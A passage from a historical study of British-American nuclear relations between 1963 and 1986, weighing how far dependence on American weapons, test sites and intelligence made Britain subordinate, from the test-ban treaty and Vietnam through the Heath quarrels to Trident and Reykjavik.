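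Oliver (1997) argues in *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1961-63* that the two leaders kept a broad unity of purpose, despite friction caused by different pressures at home and disagreement about how best to win the Cold War. That shared purpose makes it harder to credit Macmillan with changing Kennedy's mind. Kennedy wanted a test ban anyway, chiefly because he feared that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and because he hoped to isolate China. *Selling the nuclear state*, a thesis on Kennedy's testing policy, instead attributes the treaty to American domestic politics, since it calmed public fears about fallout while letting weapons development continue.

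Ashton concludes that Macmillan's part in shaping the American approach was "special but subordinate, significant and yet limited". Ashton uses "subordinate" to mean that Britain was the junior partner, not that it obeyed against its will, and in that sense the phrase fits the evidence well. Kennedy's wish for a treaty did not come from Macmillan, who also had no part in the Soviet change of mind that made one possible. But Macmillan did make Kennedy try again in the spring of 1963, when the State Department would not have pursued the matter. If Kennedy had waited for his second term, there might have been no treaty, because he was killed that November and Khrushchev fell from power the following year.

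The nuclear tie contributed to this somewhat indirectly. Jacobson and Stein conclude that Britain had far more influence in the negotiations than other countries of its size, mainly because it had nuclear weapons. It had a seat at Geneva because it was one of only three countries that had tested a bomb by 1958, and it would have had that seat without the Mutual Defence Agreement. Warhead sharing made it easier for Britain to stop testing and helped scientists such as Penney talk to the Americans on equal terms about seismology. In the decisive weeks of 1963, however, Britain relied on Macmillan's persistence and Ormsby Gore's friendship with the president. Kennedy also valued Britain more after de Gaulle turned against his plans for Europe. None of the papers from those weeks shows Macmillan using warhead cooperation as an argument.

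The treaty made Britain more dependent on the United States in one way. Britain could no longer test at Christmas Island and had no underground site of its own. Every British test after 1963 took place in Nevada, so Britain needed American permission to test a new warhead.

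## Vietnam and the quarrels of the Heath years, 1964 to 1974

When Harold Wilson became prime minister in October 1964, Britain was building submarines to carry American missiles, needed American permission to test its warheads and was about to borrow heavily to defend the pound. Yet Britain did not send troops to fight in Vietnam, which suggests that dependence did not force obedience.

### Why Britain sent no troops to Vietnam

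President Lyndon Johnson had plenty of soldiers but few allies in Vietnam, so he wanted British troops mainly for their political value. A token force would have helped, but Wilson refused to send even a "platoon of bagpipers" (Marsh, 2021, *Wilson, Callaghan and the management of Anglo-American relations, 1974-76*).

Wilson had a majority of four seats until 1966, and many of his own MPs hated the war. Britain already had a substantial number of troops defending Malaysia against Indonesia. It had also co-chaired the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina with the Soviet Union, and it could hardly have mediated while fighting on one side.

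Wilson gave Johnson diplomatic support instead, and even that was hard to sustain. In March 1965 Bundy told Johnson that the British thought their position was "not tenable without some slight help from us" (Bundy, 1965, *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*). David Bruce, still the American ambassador in London, agreed with them. In June 1966 Wilson publicly dissociated Britain from the American bombing of oil depots near Hanoi and Haiphong, but he continued to support the war in general. Britain also gave some covert help, and Marsh thinks American recognition of Britain's diplomatic and covert support eventually softened the irritation over troops.

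Wilson's public support may have been mild subordination. Hopkins and Young say he felt obliged to give it, and he knew how much Britain relied on America for money and security. But he also believed in the alliance, and might have said much the same if the pound had been stronger.

No published document seems to show anyone in Washington threatening Britain's nuclear supply over Vietnam. Britain would have been vulnerable to such a threat, because its first Polaris submarine did not go on patrol until 1968. The Americans did hold back warhead information during these years, but the British defence staff memorandum of 1987 attributes this to the halt in British testing.

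### Sterling and the forces east of Suez

Washington had a more usable lever in the pound. Foreign governments held sterling as a reserve, and American officials regarded its value as a "first line of defence" for the dollar, which speculators might attack next. They also wanted Britain to keep its forces "east of Suez", mainly in the Persian Gulf and around Singapore, so that the United States would not have to police those regions too. Kunz, in *Lyndon Johnson's Dollar Diplomacy*, describes how, between 1964 and 1967, Johnson's administration linked both issues to the future of NATO.

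Some American officials wanted to add Vietnam to the bargain. In July 1965 Bundy suggested to Johnson that a British brigade there would be worth a billion dollars when the sterling crisis came to a head. But when the Americans organised support for the pound that September, they expected only that Britain would keep its forces east of Suez and in Germany. Historians dispute how explicit the bargain was. It is also hard to call the bargain subordination, because Wilson himself wanted Britain to keep a world role.

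The Americans could not easily carry out a threat to abandon sterling, because a fall in the pound would endanger the dollar. The 1967 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* contains a Treasury request for another $100 million to support what was by then a "last ditch" defence of the exchange rate. Britain had repaid more than $1 billion of debt by that spring, but then exports were weaker than expected, the Suez Canal closed and interest rates elsewhere rose.

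Wilson devalued the pound in November 1967. In January 1968 he announced that British forces would leave the Gulf and Singapore, and he cancelled an order for American F-111 aircraft. Washington protested strongly against the withdrawal. Britain had defied its only supplier of strategic missiles just as the missiles were coming into service. But the Americans did not retaliate against the Polaris programme, and the first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in June.

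### Did the refusal cost Britain its voice?

Johnson linked the right to advise him on Vietnam to sending troops. When Wilson telephoned in February 1965 to propose flying over to discuss the war, Johnson replied that he did not tell Wilson how to run Malaysia, and that if Wilson wanted to help in Vietnam he could send some men.

Wilson's best chance to affect the war came two years later, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited London during a truce for the Vietnamese new year. Wilson hoped that Kosygin would persuade North Vietnam to accept a deal in two stages. First, the United States would stop bombing once it had a private assurance that the North would stop sending troops into the South. Then the United States would stop reinforcing its own army. An American official in London helped draft the terms, and Wilson gave them to Kosygin on 10 February 1967.

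That evening the White House sent a different version, under which the bombing would stop only after North Vietnam had stopped moving troops south. A British official had to hand Kosygin the new text at Euston station as he boarded a train for Scotland. Johnson had already sent similar terms directly to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, without showing Wilson the letter. Wilson made one more attempt over the weekend, but Johnson allowed only a few extra hours for a reply and resumed bombing on 13 February. Wilson told the Commons afterwards that peace had been close.

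Wilson probably overrated the opportunity, since Ho rejected Johnson's letter two days later and demanded an unconditional end to the bombing. But the episode damages any claim of British influence, because Washington let Wilson negotiate on its behalf and then changed the offer without warning him.

Sending a British brigade might have got Wilson more courtesy, but probably not a different answer. The White House changed the terms because it feared that North Vietnamese troops were using the truce to move south, which they would have done whether or not British soldiers were in the country. Australia did send troops, and its ministers still got little warning when Johnson limited the bombing in March 1968. Relations between the leaders had also cooled before Vietnam became an issue. In February 1964 Johnson had failed to talk Wilson's predecessor, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, out of selling British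 buses to Cuba.

The refusal seems to have done little harm to cooperation on other subjects. The two governments worked closely together during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Washington was content to let London lead on Rhodesia and the Nigerian civil war. In January 1970 Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, invited Wilson to sit in on a meeting of the National Security Council, though Hopkins and Young call the discussion "tame".

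### Heath and the Year of Europe

Edward Heath, who defeated Wilson in June 1970, cared most about joining the European Economic Community (EEC). France had vetoed British entry twice, partly because it feared Britain would act for the Americans inside the EEC. Heath therefore avoided the phrase "special relationship" and spoke of a "natural relationship" instead. But he was the only European leader who publicly backed Nixon over Vietnam, and his officials were discussing with the Americans how to improve Polaris.

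In 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked Thomas Brimelow of the British Foreign Office to help draft a Soviet-American agreement on preventing nuclear war. The Soviets had proposed that the superpowers renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other, which would have undermined NATO. Brimelow helped turn this into a much vaguer promise to avoid war. Britain had real influence on the agreement's wording, but mainly because Brimelow knew the Soviet Union well and Kissinger distrusted the State Department.

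Britain joined the EEC on 1 January 1973. On 23 April Kissinger announced a "Year of Europe", in which the United States and its allies would sign a declaration of principles covering trade, money and defence together. Nixon and Kissinger thought it unfair that the Europeans competed with America economically while relying on it for protection. The British Treasury suspected that Washington would use its troops in Europe to extract trade concessions. Heath was furious that Kissinger had announced the initiative without consulting any Europeans.

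The worst of the quarrel was about procedure, and the British were partly to blame. In *A strained partnership?*, a history based on archives in both countries, Robb (2014) finds that the cabinet secretary, Sir Burke Trend, told Kissinger in March that Britain would work on the declaration with the Americans alone. Trend expressed interest again in May. Heath opposed working with the Americans alone because he wanted to consult Britain's new partners, but nobody told Kissinger. In July, after France had objected to the two-way talks, Heath told Nixon that Britain would pass the contents of its discussions with the Americans to every EEC member. It would not tell the Americans what the Europeans said among themselves.

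Kissinger thought the British had broken an agreement. When Trend came to Washington on 30 July and at first refused to hand over records of the European discussions, Kissinger told him that the United States would treat such friends "as they did with Luxembourg".

### What Washington cut off in August 1973

Popular accounts often describe what followed as a suspension of intelligence and nuclear cooperation. The evidence for the intelligence cut is good. The Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President’s Assistant* records Kissinger telling Nixon on 9 August 1973 that he was cutting the British off from "intelligence special information". He was acting through the heads of the agencies so that the cut would not appear to come from the White House, and was presenting it as a review of all such arrangements. "No special relations.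 Correct," Nixon replied. Robb cannot establish which intelligence stopped, but British papers from that month suggest some did. The British Joint Intelligence Committee met four times in August and September to discuss the American action.

The nuclear "suspension", as Robb calls it, was narrower, and his evidence shows a delay. British officials were desperate to know whether Washington would sell them Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. By arrangement with Kissinger, the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, postponed a meeting with them on the pretext that he had not had time to read the papers. He was still refusing to see them at the end of August. The Office of the Historian's *United Kingdom, 1973–1976* shows that the delay had begun in late July, when Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt advised against sending London a message about its missiles in the middle of the dispute.

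Yet the two sides never quite stopped talking about nuclear weapons. Kissinger explained the American position on Poseidon to Trend on 30 July, the day of the Luxembourg remark. By 5 September he and Schlesinger were discussing a version for Britain without separately aimed warheads, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. The Americans delayed a decision about a future missile for a little over a month, but nothing in these papers suggests that they stopped supplying the Polaris submarines already in service.

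Kissinger also tried to put pressure on Britain by asking the US Treasury to stop giving it special information about monetary talks. He saw France's request for American nuclear help as another source of pressure. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'French Nuclear Discussion'* (1973) records his talk with Schlesinger on 9 August about how such help might affect the British position on Polaris. Kissinger thought the British "might buck up" if they knew Washington had another option.

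No document gives a date for the end of the intelligence cut, but it seems to have lasted weeks rather than months. On 6 October, when war broke out in the Middle East, Kissinger was again confiding in the British ambassador, Lord Cromer. The Nixon Library's *TELCON Lord Cromer* (1973) records Kissinger outlining American strategy "for the Prime Minister only".

The pressure changed how Heath handled the negotiations, but not his position. He agreed to discuss the declaration with the Americans alone, which he had previously refused to do, and dropped his plan to give full records to the other EEC members. On 7 September a British diplomat briefed Sonnenfeldt on what the Europeans were saying. But the draft that the EEC delivered on 19 September still kept economic questions separate from defence, which Britain had wanted and Kissinger had been trying to prevent.

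Heath's reversal meets the definition of subordination, because he abandoned his chosen course after Washington put at risk things that Britain depended on. Officials had told him in 1970 that the deterrent was "entirely dependent" on American information and material. But Washington cut intelligence and stalled on missiles at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which made him change course. He also gave up fairly little, and he had wanted some sort of declaration from the start.

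### The October war

A few weeks later Heath refused the Americans far more important requests. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Britain got over 60 per cent of its petroleum from Arab states, and Heath was determined to stay neutral. According to Robb, he would not let American aircraft fly reconnaissance from British bases in Cyprus, because he expected the results to reach Israel. He also made clear that Washington should not ask to use airfields in Britain for its airlift of arms.

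Kissinger, by now secretary of state as well, wanted Britain to propose a ceasefire at the United Nations that would send both sides back to their earlier positions. He guaranteed that Egypt would accept. The British ambassador in Cairo asked the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, who said he would not accept it, and Britain declined to make the proposal. On 13 October Kissinger and Schlesinger discussed whether to use nuclear cooperation to change British policy, and Kissinger decided against it.

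Late on 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together to enforce a ceasefire. He wrote that the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone if the United States would not join in. Kissinger and a few other officials met that night while Nixon slept. They put American forces around the world, including those in Britain, on DEFCON 3, a heightened state of readiness. The National Security Archive attributes the order to Schlesinger and Kissinger, who meant it to deter Soviet intervention.

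Accounts differ on what Britain knew about the alert. Robb finds that Kissinger telephoned Cromer at 1:03 a.m. in Washington, about 6 a.m. in London, told him of it and asked for "very strong support". Cromer was the only European ambassador to learn what was in Brezhnev's letter. For reasons that remain unclear, Cromer's news did not reach Heath before the alert became public, and Heath ordered an inquiry. The Irish Times article *Heath angry at Nixon over nuclear threat to Soviets*, based on files released later, reports instead that Kissinger apparently misled Cromer. Heath learned of the alert from news reports while sitting in the Commons. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already detected it but assumed that Downing Street knew.

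Hansard (1973) fits Robb's version somewhat better. On 7 November the MP Tom Driberg pointed out that Douglas-Home, now foreign secretary, had admitted to being informed early on 25 October, and asked why he had told the House that day that he had no information. The failure was therefore probably British, at least in part. But even on Robb's account, Kissinger told Cromer about a decision the Americans had already made, so he was notifying Britain rather than consulting it.

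Britain had no right to more. Douglas-Home told MPs that the Americans would have to consult Britain before using the bases but must be free to alert their forces anywhere. Macmillan had said much the same about fifteen-minute readiness in 1957. Heath could only criticise the alert in public, and he did. He thought it excessive and suspected that Nixon wanted to distract attention from the Watergate scandal.

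### Sixteen ways to punish Britain

Kissinger was angry enough to stop some intelligence sharing a second time that autumn. He also asked the State Department how else he might punish the British. Springsteen sent him sixteen options, in order of severity, in *Briefing Memorandum From the Acting Assistant Secretary of State*. The mildest was to summon Cromer for a complaint. Options in the middle of the list included keeping the Concorde airliner out of American airports and backing Spain over Gibraltar. Those near the end included cancelling the exchange of nuclear information, letting the provisions on nuclear materials lapse and ending all intelligence cooperation.

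The paper is evidence of how Washington judged its leverage. Springsteen warned that harsher steps were less likely to improve British behaviour, and that Britain might respond with "either retaliation or non-support of our initiatives in other fields". Cancelling the nuclear information exchange would probably unravel all nuclear defence cooperation. It also required the Americans to give notice before 1 January 1974, which they did not do.

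The intelligence agencies had their own reasons to keep cooperating. Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis*, drawing on released British files, reports that the CIA and the National Security Agency largely ignored Kissinger's order to block cooperation. If so, the close working contacts that made Britain dependent on American intelligence also made it harder for Kissinger to cut it off.

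American strategy also made it harder to threaten Britain's missile supply. In February 1973 Kissinger had recorded the view, in *Memorandum for the President's File by the President's Assistant*, that a separate British deterrent was important because massive retaliation was no longer a workable strategy. Cutting off Polaris to punish Heath would have destroyed that deterrent and weakened NATO, whereas Kissinger could delay an answer on Poseidon with almost no harm to the United States.

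The quarrel did not stop the next stage of nuclear cooperation. In the autumn Heath chose the upgrade later called Chevaline instead of buying Poseidon. He delayed telling the Americans because relations were so bad. Nixon approved American help with the upgrade on 17 January 1974, on Kissinger's recommendation.

By then Kissinger wanted British support at a conference on the oil crisis in Washington in February. To get it, he threatened to outbid other countries for oil and linked the American defence of Europe in general to agreement on energy. Robb finds that he did not use nuclear or intelligence cooperation as leverage. Heath sided with Washington against France, mainly because he needed to stop competitive bidding from pushing up the price of oil. Kissinger drew a broader lesson, telling his deputy that "if we really throw our weight around we can have our own way".

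### Wilson and Callaghan make up

Heath lost the election of February 1974, and Wilson returned with James Callaghan as foreign secretary. They set out at once to repair relations with Washington. On 19 March Callaghan told the Commons that he rejected the idea of a Europe built in opposition to America. According to Marsh, the two men also used private messages and a carefully prepared meeting with Kissinger in London on 28 March, where Kissinger declared that what used to be called the special relationship was "in full force". By June the allies had agreed a declaration on Atlantic relations in Ottawa.

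The new government kept the nuclear programme that Heath had arranged, despite opposition within the Labour Party. It also needed to cut defence spending, and it consulted the Americans in detail before announcing the cuts, which gave American officials a chance to say which British assets they valued most. Britain stayed in its Cyprus bases, which the Americans used for gathering intelligence, and let them expand on the Indian Ocean island of Diego Garcia. Frank Cooper, the senior official at the Ministry of Defence, wrote in 1976 that "we bowed to American pressure over remaining in Cyprus".

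Cyprus looks like another case of subordination, but the nuclear tie was probably not the main reason. Callaghan told Kissinger of the decision in November 1974, when Britain badly needed American goodwill towards the pound. The clearest nuclear threats came later, in June 1975, when Schlesinger warned the British defence secretary, Roy Mason, that further cuts would make Washington "reconsider certain of their bilateral arrangements". Schlesinger reportedly spoke of ending cooperation on intelligence and Polaris. The American embassy in London was alarmed enough to ask the State Department twice to limit the damage.

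Wilson decided the threats were a bluff and, by 1976, largely ignored them. Robb thinks Wilson was right that Washington would not permanently break the defence relationship, but wrong about how far the cuts had lowered Britain's standing. Later that year, after Callaghan succeeded Wilson, Britain had to ask the International Monetary Fund for a loan. According to the Office of the Historian, American officials agreed that October to be "exquisitely careful" not to suggest they would plead Britain's case with the Fund.

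## From the comprehensive test-ban talks to Reykjavik, 1977 to 1986

In July 1977 Callaghan's government entered talks with the United States and the Soviet Union on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, including the underground explosions that the 1963 treaty allowed. Britain was again included because it had nuclear weapons. But it tested its warheads in Nevada, so an American decision to stop testing would have ended British tests too.

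### Ten stations for Britain

The three governments agreed in principle on an initial three-year ban. They would check compliance partly through "national seismic stations", monitoring posts on each country's territory. A Foreign Office paper, *Comprehensive Test Ban (CTB) Negotiations* (1978), records that the Americans asked for ten stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviet negotiators replied that the United States and Britain should then have ten each.

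The Soviet demand for ten stations made little technical sense, because Britain did not test at home. The proposed sites included distant dependencies and some places that Britain no longer ruled. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) had to warn colonial governors about the plan, and told them that the talks might finish by mid-1979, in papers now in its *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1979). Privately, the FCO judged the demand "purely political". Moscow wanted all three powers to accept equal obligations, and did not much mind where the stations went.

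Britain approved one station. Its officials thought they could probably find nine more harmless sites, though the FCO noted that some had so much natural ground noise that a station there could detect explosions only within a few tens of kilometres. Officials thought the Soviet side might accept fewer British stations if the Americans asked for fewer in the Soviet Union. The FCO believed about six there would be enough for a three-year treaty, but London would have to raise this with Washington first, because a lower number might lose the treaty votes in the US Senate.

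By April 1979 Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, had lost patience with Britain's refusal to accept more than one station. He described a "deadlock" over it in a letter to David Owen, the foreign secretary. The Soviet Union had accepted ten stations, which Vance thought was the most intrusive verification in any arms control agreement yet. He wanted Britain to move more than halfway towards the Soviet position. Kingman Brewster, the American ambassador in London, advised against delivering the letter because Britain was about to hold an election. If the Conservatives won, he did not want them to discover that Washington had just sided with Moscow against Britain. Vance gave way and had a note passed to senior officials instead, according to the Office of the Historian.

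A three-way agreement needed British consent, which gave Britain something close to a veto. Britain used it to resist a request from the United States, which supplied Britain's missiles and test site but did not threaten to withdraw either. British resistance probably did not prevent a treaty, however. The American weapons laboratories and military chiefs disliked the ban, President Carter was giving priority to the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what support remained in the Senate. The three governments suspended the talks in 1980.

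### Trident and British views on arms control

The Conservatives under Margaret Thatcher won the election in May 1979. Brewster had predicted that their main concern would be to prevent a test ban from limiting Britain's future as a nuclear power. They wanted a successor to Polaris, and Britain would have to test a new warhead for it.

They also needed an American missile. In *A Foregone Conclusion?*, a thesis using archives in both countries, Doyle (2015) disputes the common view that Washington was always going to sell Britain Trident. She finds that Carter and then Reagan agreed to the sale only when it suited them, bargained hard over the terms and disregarded British interests that clashed with their own priorities. The sale brought the United States only modest benefits. Doyle also counts technical dependence among the influences on Britain's decisions, and she calls the defence relationship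 transactional.

If she is right, a British government that wanted Trident had good reason not to obstruct American arms control. In his letter congratulating Thatcher, Carter mentioned SALT and "future nuclear cooperation" together, and Brewster hoped to win the Conservatives' help on both SALT and the test ban. Thatcher's government publicly supported SALT II. This did not amount to subordination, because none of these papers contains a threat and Britain had its own reasons to want the treaty ratified.

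After Reagan replaced Carter, the same policy on testing served both Britain's wish for Trident and its wish to please Washington, because Reagan had no interest in reviving the test-ban talks. Before the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Thatcher told him she was "puzzled" that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, still pressed for a full ban he could not get. She suggested looking at further limits on testing, but she had no wish to urge reluctant American officials towards a ban, as Macmillan had done for years.

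### The Falklands and Grenada

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, three weeks after Britain and the United States agreed the sale of Trident II. American officials were divided. Alexander Haig, now secretary of state, tried to mediate, and some of his colleagues valued Argentina as an ally against communism in Latin America. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, was already speeding supplies to the British, including fuel and advanced Sidewinder air-to-air missiles. The administration sided openly with Britain on 30 April, after Argentina rejected Haig's terms.

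Thatcher's determination to fight made American neutrality harder to sustain, but the Argentine refusal probably did as much to end it. The nuclear partnership does not seem to have mattered much. The two countries' navies and intelligence services were used to working together, partly because of Polaris, but Weinberger also thought Britain was in the right. When Reagan telephoned on 31 May to urge a ceasefire before Argentina was completely defeated, Thatcher refused. Reagan still did not withhold the American supplies she was fighting with or the American missiles she was waiting for.

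The American invasion of Grenada, a Caribbean island in the Commonwealth with the Queen as its head of state, humiliated Thatcher. After a coup there in October 1983, neighbouring states asked the United States to intervene. On the evening of 24 October Reagan sent Thatcher a message saying he was considering the request and would welcome her views. A few hours later he sent another saying he had decided to go ahead. She telephoned to object, but American troops landed the next morning.

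Reagan had made his decision before Thatcher's answer could reach him, so he had not consulted her in any useful sense. Britain was not subordinate either, since it took no part in the invasion, criticised it and abstained when the UN Security Council voted to deplore it. The timing was awkward, because American cruise missiles were due at Greenham Common in Berkshire in November. Their use would be a "joint decision" under the understanding that Attlee and Churchill had obtained, and Thatcher's critics asked what such a promise was worth if Reagan could invade a Commonwealth country without listening to her.

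### The four points on missile defence

In 1983 Reagan announced research into a shield against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He hoped it would make nuclear weapons unnecessary. Thatcher believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace in Europe, and a small force like Britain's would lose much of its value if the Soviet Union built its own shield.

She took her doubts to Camp David, the president's country retreat, on 22 December 1984, a few days after meeting Gorbachev in England. According to No.10's *Record of a Meeting Between the Prime Minister and President Reagan* (1984), she supported the research but warned that deployment would mean renegotiating two treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which tightly limited missile defences. She expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles, and thought each side would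 be tempted to strike the other's defences first. According to the American record, the Reagan Library's *Thatcher-Reagan meeting at Camp David* (1984), she added that even a system that worked 95 per cent of the time would let through enough weapons to kill over 60 million people.

Thatcher then asked her officials to draft a statement for her press conference, and Reagan approved it. It made four points:

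1. The West wanted balance with the Soviet Union, not superiority.
2. Because of treaty obligations, any deployment of SDI would have to be a matter for negotiation.
3. The aim was to strengthen deterrence.
4. East–West talks should seek security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides.

Reagan gave up little that day. He told Thatcher that he had not decided whether to deploy SDI and would not violate the ABM Treaty. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, also accepted that the United States would have to negotiate over deployment. But the Pentagon did not want American negotiators to discuss SDI with the Soviet Union, and George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, was about to meet the Soviet foreign minister in Geneva. In his memoirs, excerpted as *MT's visit to Camp David*, Shultz wrote that the statement gave him "some running room". Because Reagan had agreed to the statement,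 Shultz's instructions would have to reflect it.

Thatcher changed what the United States was prepared to discuss at Geneva, or at least settled an argument in Shultz's favour. This was the clearest British influence on American nuclear policy since 1963 and, much as in 1963, it came from a prime minister helping one part of a divided administration. Warhead cooperation contributed little to that influence. Thatcher admitted at Camp David that Britain might not know all the technical facts about SDI, and Reagan had to offer her a briefing. Owen (2016), in *Thatcher kept FCO officials in the dark over Reagan security briefing*, reports that Downing Street did not tell the Foreign Office about the offer for more than a week.

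The four points contained little about SDI testing and did not bind the Americans on it for long. In October 1985 the administration announced a broader reading of the ABM Treaty that would allow it to test more of SDI.

### British bases for the Libyan raid

In April 1986 Reagan asked to use American F-111 bombers based in England to attack Libya, which he blamed for a bomb in a Berlin nightclub that had killed American soldiers. In January, Thatcher had said publicly that retaliatory strikes were against international law. She agreed to Reagan's request, but only after what the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of MT's private files for 1986* calls "uncomfortable toing and froing". She insisted that the Americans justify the raid as self-defence under the UN Charter and not talk of retaliation. Afterwards she read their public statements closely and took some comfort from them.

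Thatcher may have strengthened the American legal case for bombing Libya in 1986, though Reagan's lawyers would probably have cited self-defence anyway. Britain had a say because some of the bombers were based on its territory. A British refusal might have made the raid smaller but would probably not have prevented it, since aircraft carriers also took part and the raid went ahead even though France refused to let the bombers fly over it.

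It is harder to say whether Thatcher gave in against her own judgement, because the main British file on the raid remains closed. She had changed her position since January, and the decision left her rather isolated in her cabinet. But the nightclub bombing had given her a new reason to agree, and she felt Britain owed Reagan something for the Falklands. The British ambassador in Washington was delighted with the goodwill, which he compared to cheques he could now cash around town.

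### What Reagan offered Gorbachev

Any such credit Thatcher had earned in Washington brought her little information. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Selections from MT's files as Prime Minister, 1986-88*, Downing Street was learning about American policy towards the Soviet Union in the summer of 1986 from the British ambassador in Moscow, who heard about it from his American counterpart. Reagan and Gorbachev were due to meet in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October, supposedly to prepare for a later summit, and Thatcher sent Reagan a letter of advice on that assumption. *From Reykjavik to Fulton*, an archival study of the summit and its aftermath, reports that the Americans preferred Reykjavik to London partly to keep some distance from her.

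According to the Office of the Historian, Gorbachev arrived with proposals to halve strategic weapons, those that can reach the other superpower's territory, and to remove American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both sides to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine space-based defences to the laboratory.

The two men then made increasingly sweeping offers. *National Security Decision Directive 250*, which Reagan issued three weeks later, sets out the written ones. Both sides would halve their strategic weapons by 1991. The Soviet Union wanted to eliminate the rest, including bombers, by the end of 1996. The Americans proposed to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles, which travel through space and reach their targets within about half an hour, by the same date, but to keep bombers and low-flying cruise missiles. After that, either side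 could deploy defences. In conversation Reagan went further and suggested eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks collapsed because he would not restrict SDI to the laboratory.

An American official had telephoned Charles Powell, Thatcher's private secretary, on the second day of the summit to describe a tentative deal on intermediate-range missiles. But Thatcher only learned how far Reagan had gone when she spoke to him on 13 October. The two governments' records of that call conflict. In the British record, Reagan said he had offered to eliminate all American and Soviet nuclear weapons in ten years. In the American one, he mentioned only ballistic missiles. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation points out that White House staff "redid" their version a week later, and argues they did it to hide what he had said. When Thatcher brought up Soviet superiority in conventional forces,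 Reagan recommended a Tom Clancy thriller in which NATO wins a war in Europe without nuclear weapons.

### Why Trident was at risk

Reagan assured Thatcher that British and French weapons had not been under discussion. But Trident is a ballistic missile, and if the United States scrapped its own by the end of 1996, nobody would be left to supply or service Britain's. American officials noted that the new British submarines were due to enter service that year.

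Even if Britain had found a way to keep its missiles, they would have become less useful. The American offer would have allowed the Soviet Union to deploy defences once the superpowers had disarmed, and Reagan's directive listed guarding against "third country ballistic missiles" among the purposes of such defences. Britain would have been one of those third countries. It might also have come under pressure to disarm, since Shultz told NATO ministers that the plan would not be practical unless Britain, France and China eventually joined.

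Powell's speaking note for Thatcher, *Camp David* (Powell, 1986), explains that Britain did not want to switch to cruise missiles because they had a shorter range, were easier to shoot down, and would cost more, since Britain would need so many. The note also claims that the Soviet side had twice as many tanks and tactical aircraft as NATO and three times as much artillery, so Western Europe needed missiles that were certain to get through.

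Thatcher also faced a political danger. The Labour leader, Neil Kinnock, wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons, and could now say that Reagan agreed with him. On 14 November she told Shultz in Washington that she could not accept "the second five years", meaning the abolition of ballistic missiles after the first 50 per cent cut. *My Meeting with Prime Minister Thatcher* (Cooper, 1986), a report drafted for Reagan that evening, records her warning that the plan would "cause you to lose me and the British nation" and bring Labour to power. Macmillan had used much the same argument at Nassau, when Gaitskell led Labour.

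### What she obtained at Camp David

Thatcher met Reagan at Camp David on 15 November and again left with an agreed statement, which she read out at her *Press Conference after Camp David talks (nuclear weapons and arms control)*. Two documents from 13 November help to show what she achieved. Powell's note lists what she wanted, and a State Department brief for Shultz, *Your Meeting with UK Prime Minister Thatcher* (Thomas, 1986), sets out what the Americans were already willing to say before she arrived. The last column of the table also draws on Reagan's directive.

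| What Thatcher wanted | What the statement said | American position beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Support for supplying Trident to Britain | Reagan's "full support" | Already in Shultz's talking points |
| The United States to keep modernising its own missiles | Reaffirmed, including Trident | Reagan had ordered that current plans continue |
| Nuclear deterrence as the basis of NATO strategy | Effective deterrents "based upon a mix of systems" | Accepted, but in time without ballistic missiles |
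| No missile cuts beyond 50 per cent unless the conventional balance improved | Conventional disparities would matter more, but no condition | Conventional arms talks should accompany nuclear cuts |
| An end to the ten-year goal of abolishing ballistic missiles | No mention of it | Reagan had told the Joint Chiefs to plan for it |

Reagan had agreed to sell Trident in 1982, and Thomas had put the Trident assurance in Shultz's brief before Thatcher landed. The assurance still got the headlines and was useful to her in British politics. The Sunday Times story *Thatcher wins Reagan pledge to sell Trident* (Connell, 1986) presented it as something she had won.

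Thatcher had more effect on what the Americans said publicly about arms control. According to the same brief to Shultz, the administration did "not have in mind a joint statement". Thatcher got one. It gave priority to the 50 per cent cut, an agreement on intermediate-range missiles and a ban on chemical weapons, and did not mention the second five years. When an MP asked in December about abolishing strategic missiles, the foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, could answer by citing the Camp David agreement on effective deterrence (Hansard, 1986).

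But the silence also hid a disagreement. Thatcher's foreign policy adviser, Sir Percy Cradock, thought the ten-year goal was still there, "but mercifully less obvious". Six days later Thatcher told a French newspaper that NATO's mix of weapons would have to include strategic ballistic missiles, something she had not persuaded Reagan to say.

Thatcher made concessions too. Powell had written that Britain would still prefer a deal that left some American cruise and Pershing missiles in Europe, but she endorsed removing them all. When a reporter asked whether she had traded this for the promise on Trident, she denied it and pointed out that she had already supported the deal twice in the Commons. She had also backed earlier American proposals on these missiles, so it would have been hard to turn against one now. On SDI, she said research should continue until it was clear whether the system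 was feasible. The Times' *Reagan tells Thatcher Soviet-US deal would not affect UK deterrent* (1986) reported that people saw the word "feasibility" as a fudge to please Reagan, since the Americans were likely to take it as permission to test in space.

### Who ended the ten-year goal?

In her memoirs, Thatcher presented Camp David as proof that she could influence Reagan on fundamental questions. *From Reykjavik to Fulton* concludes that she was not alone in changing his mind, because his own officials were alarmed too.

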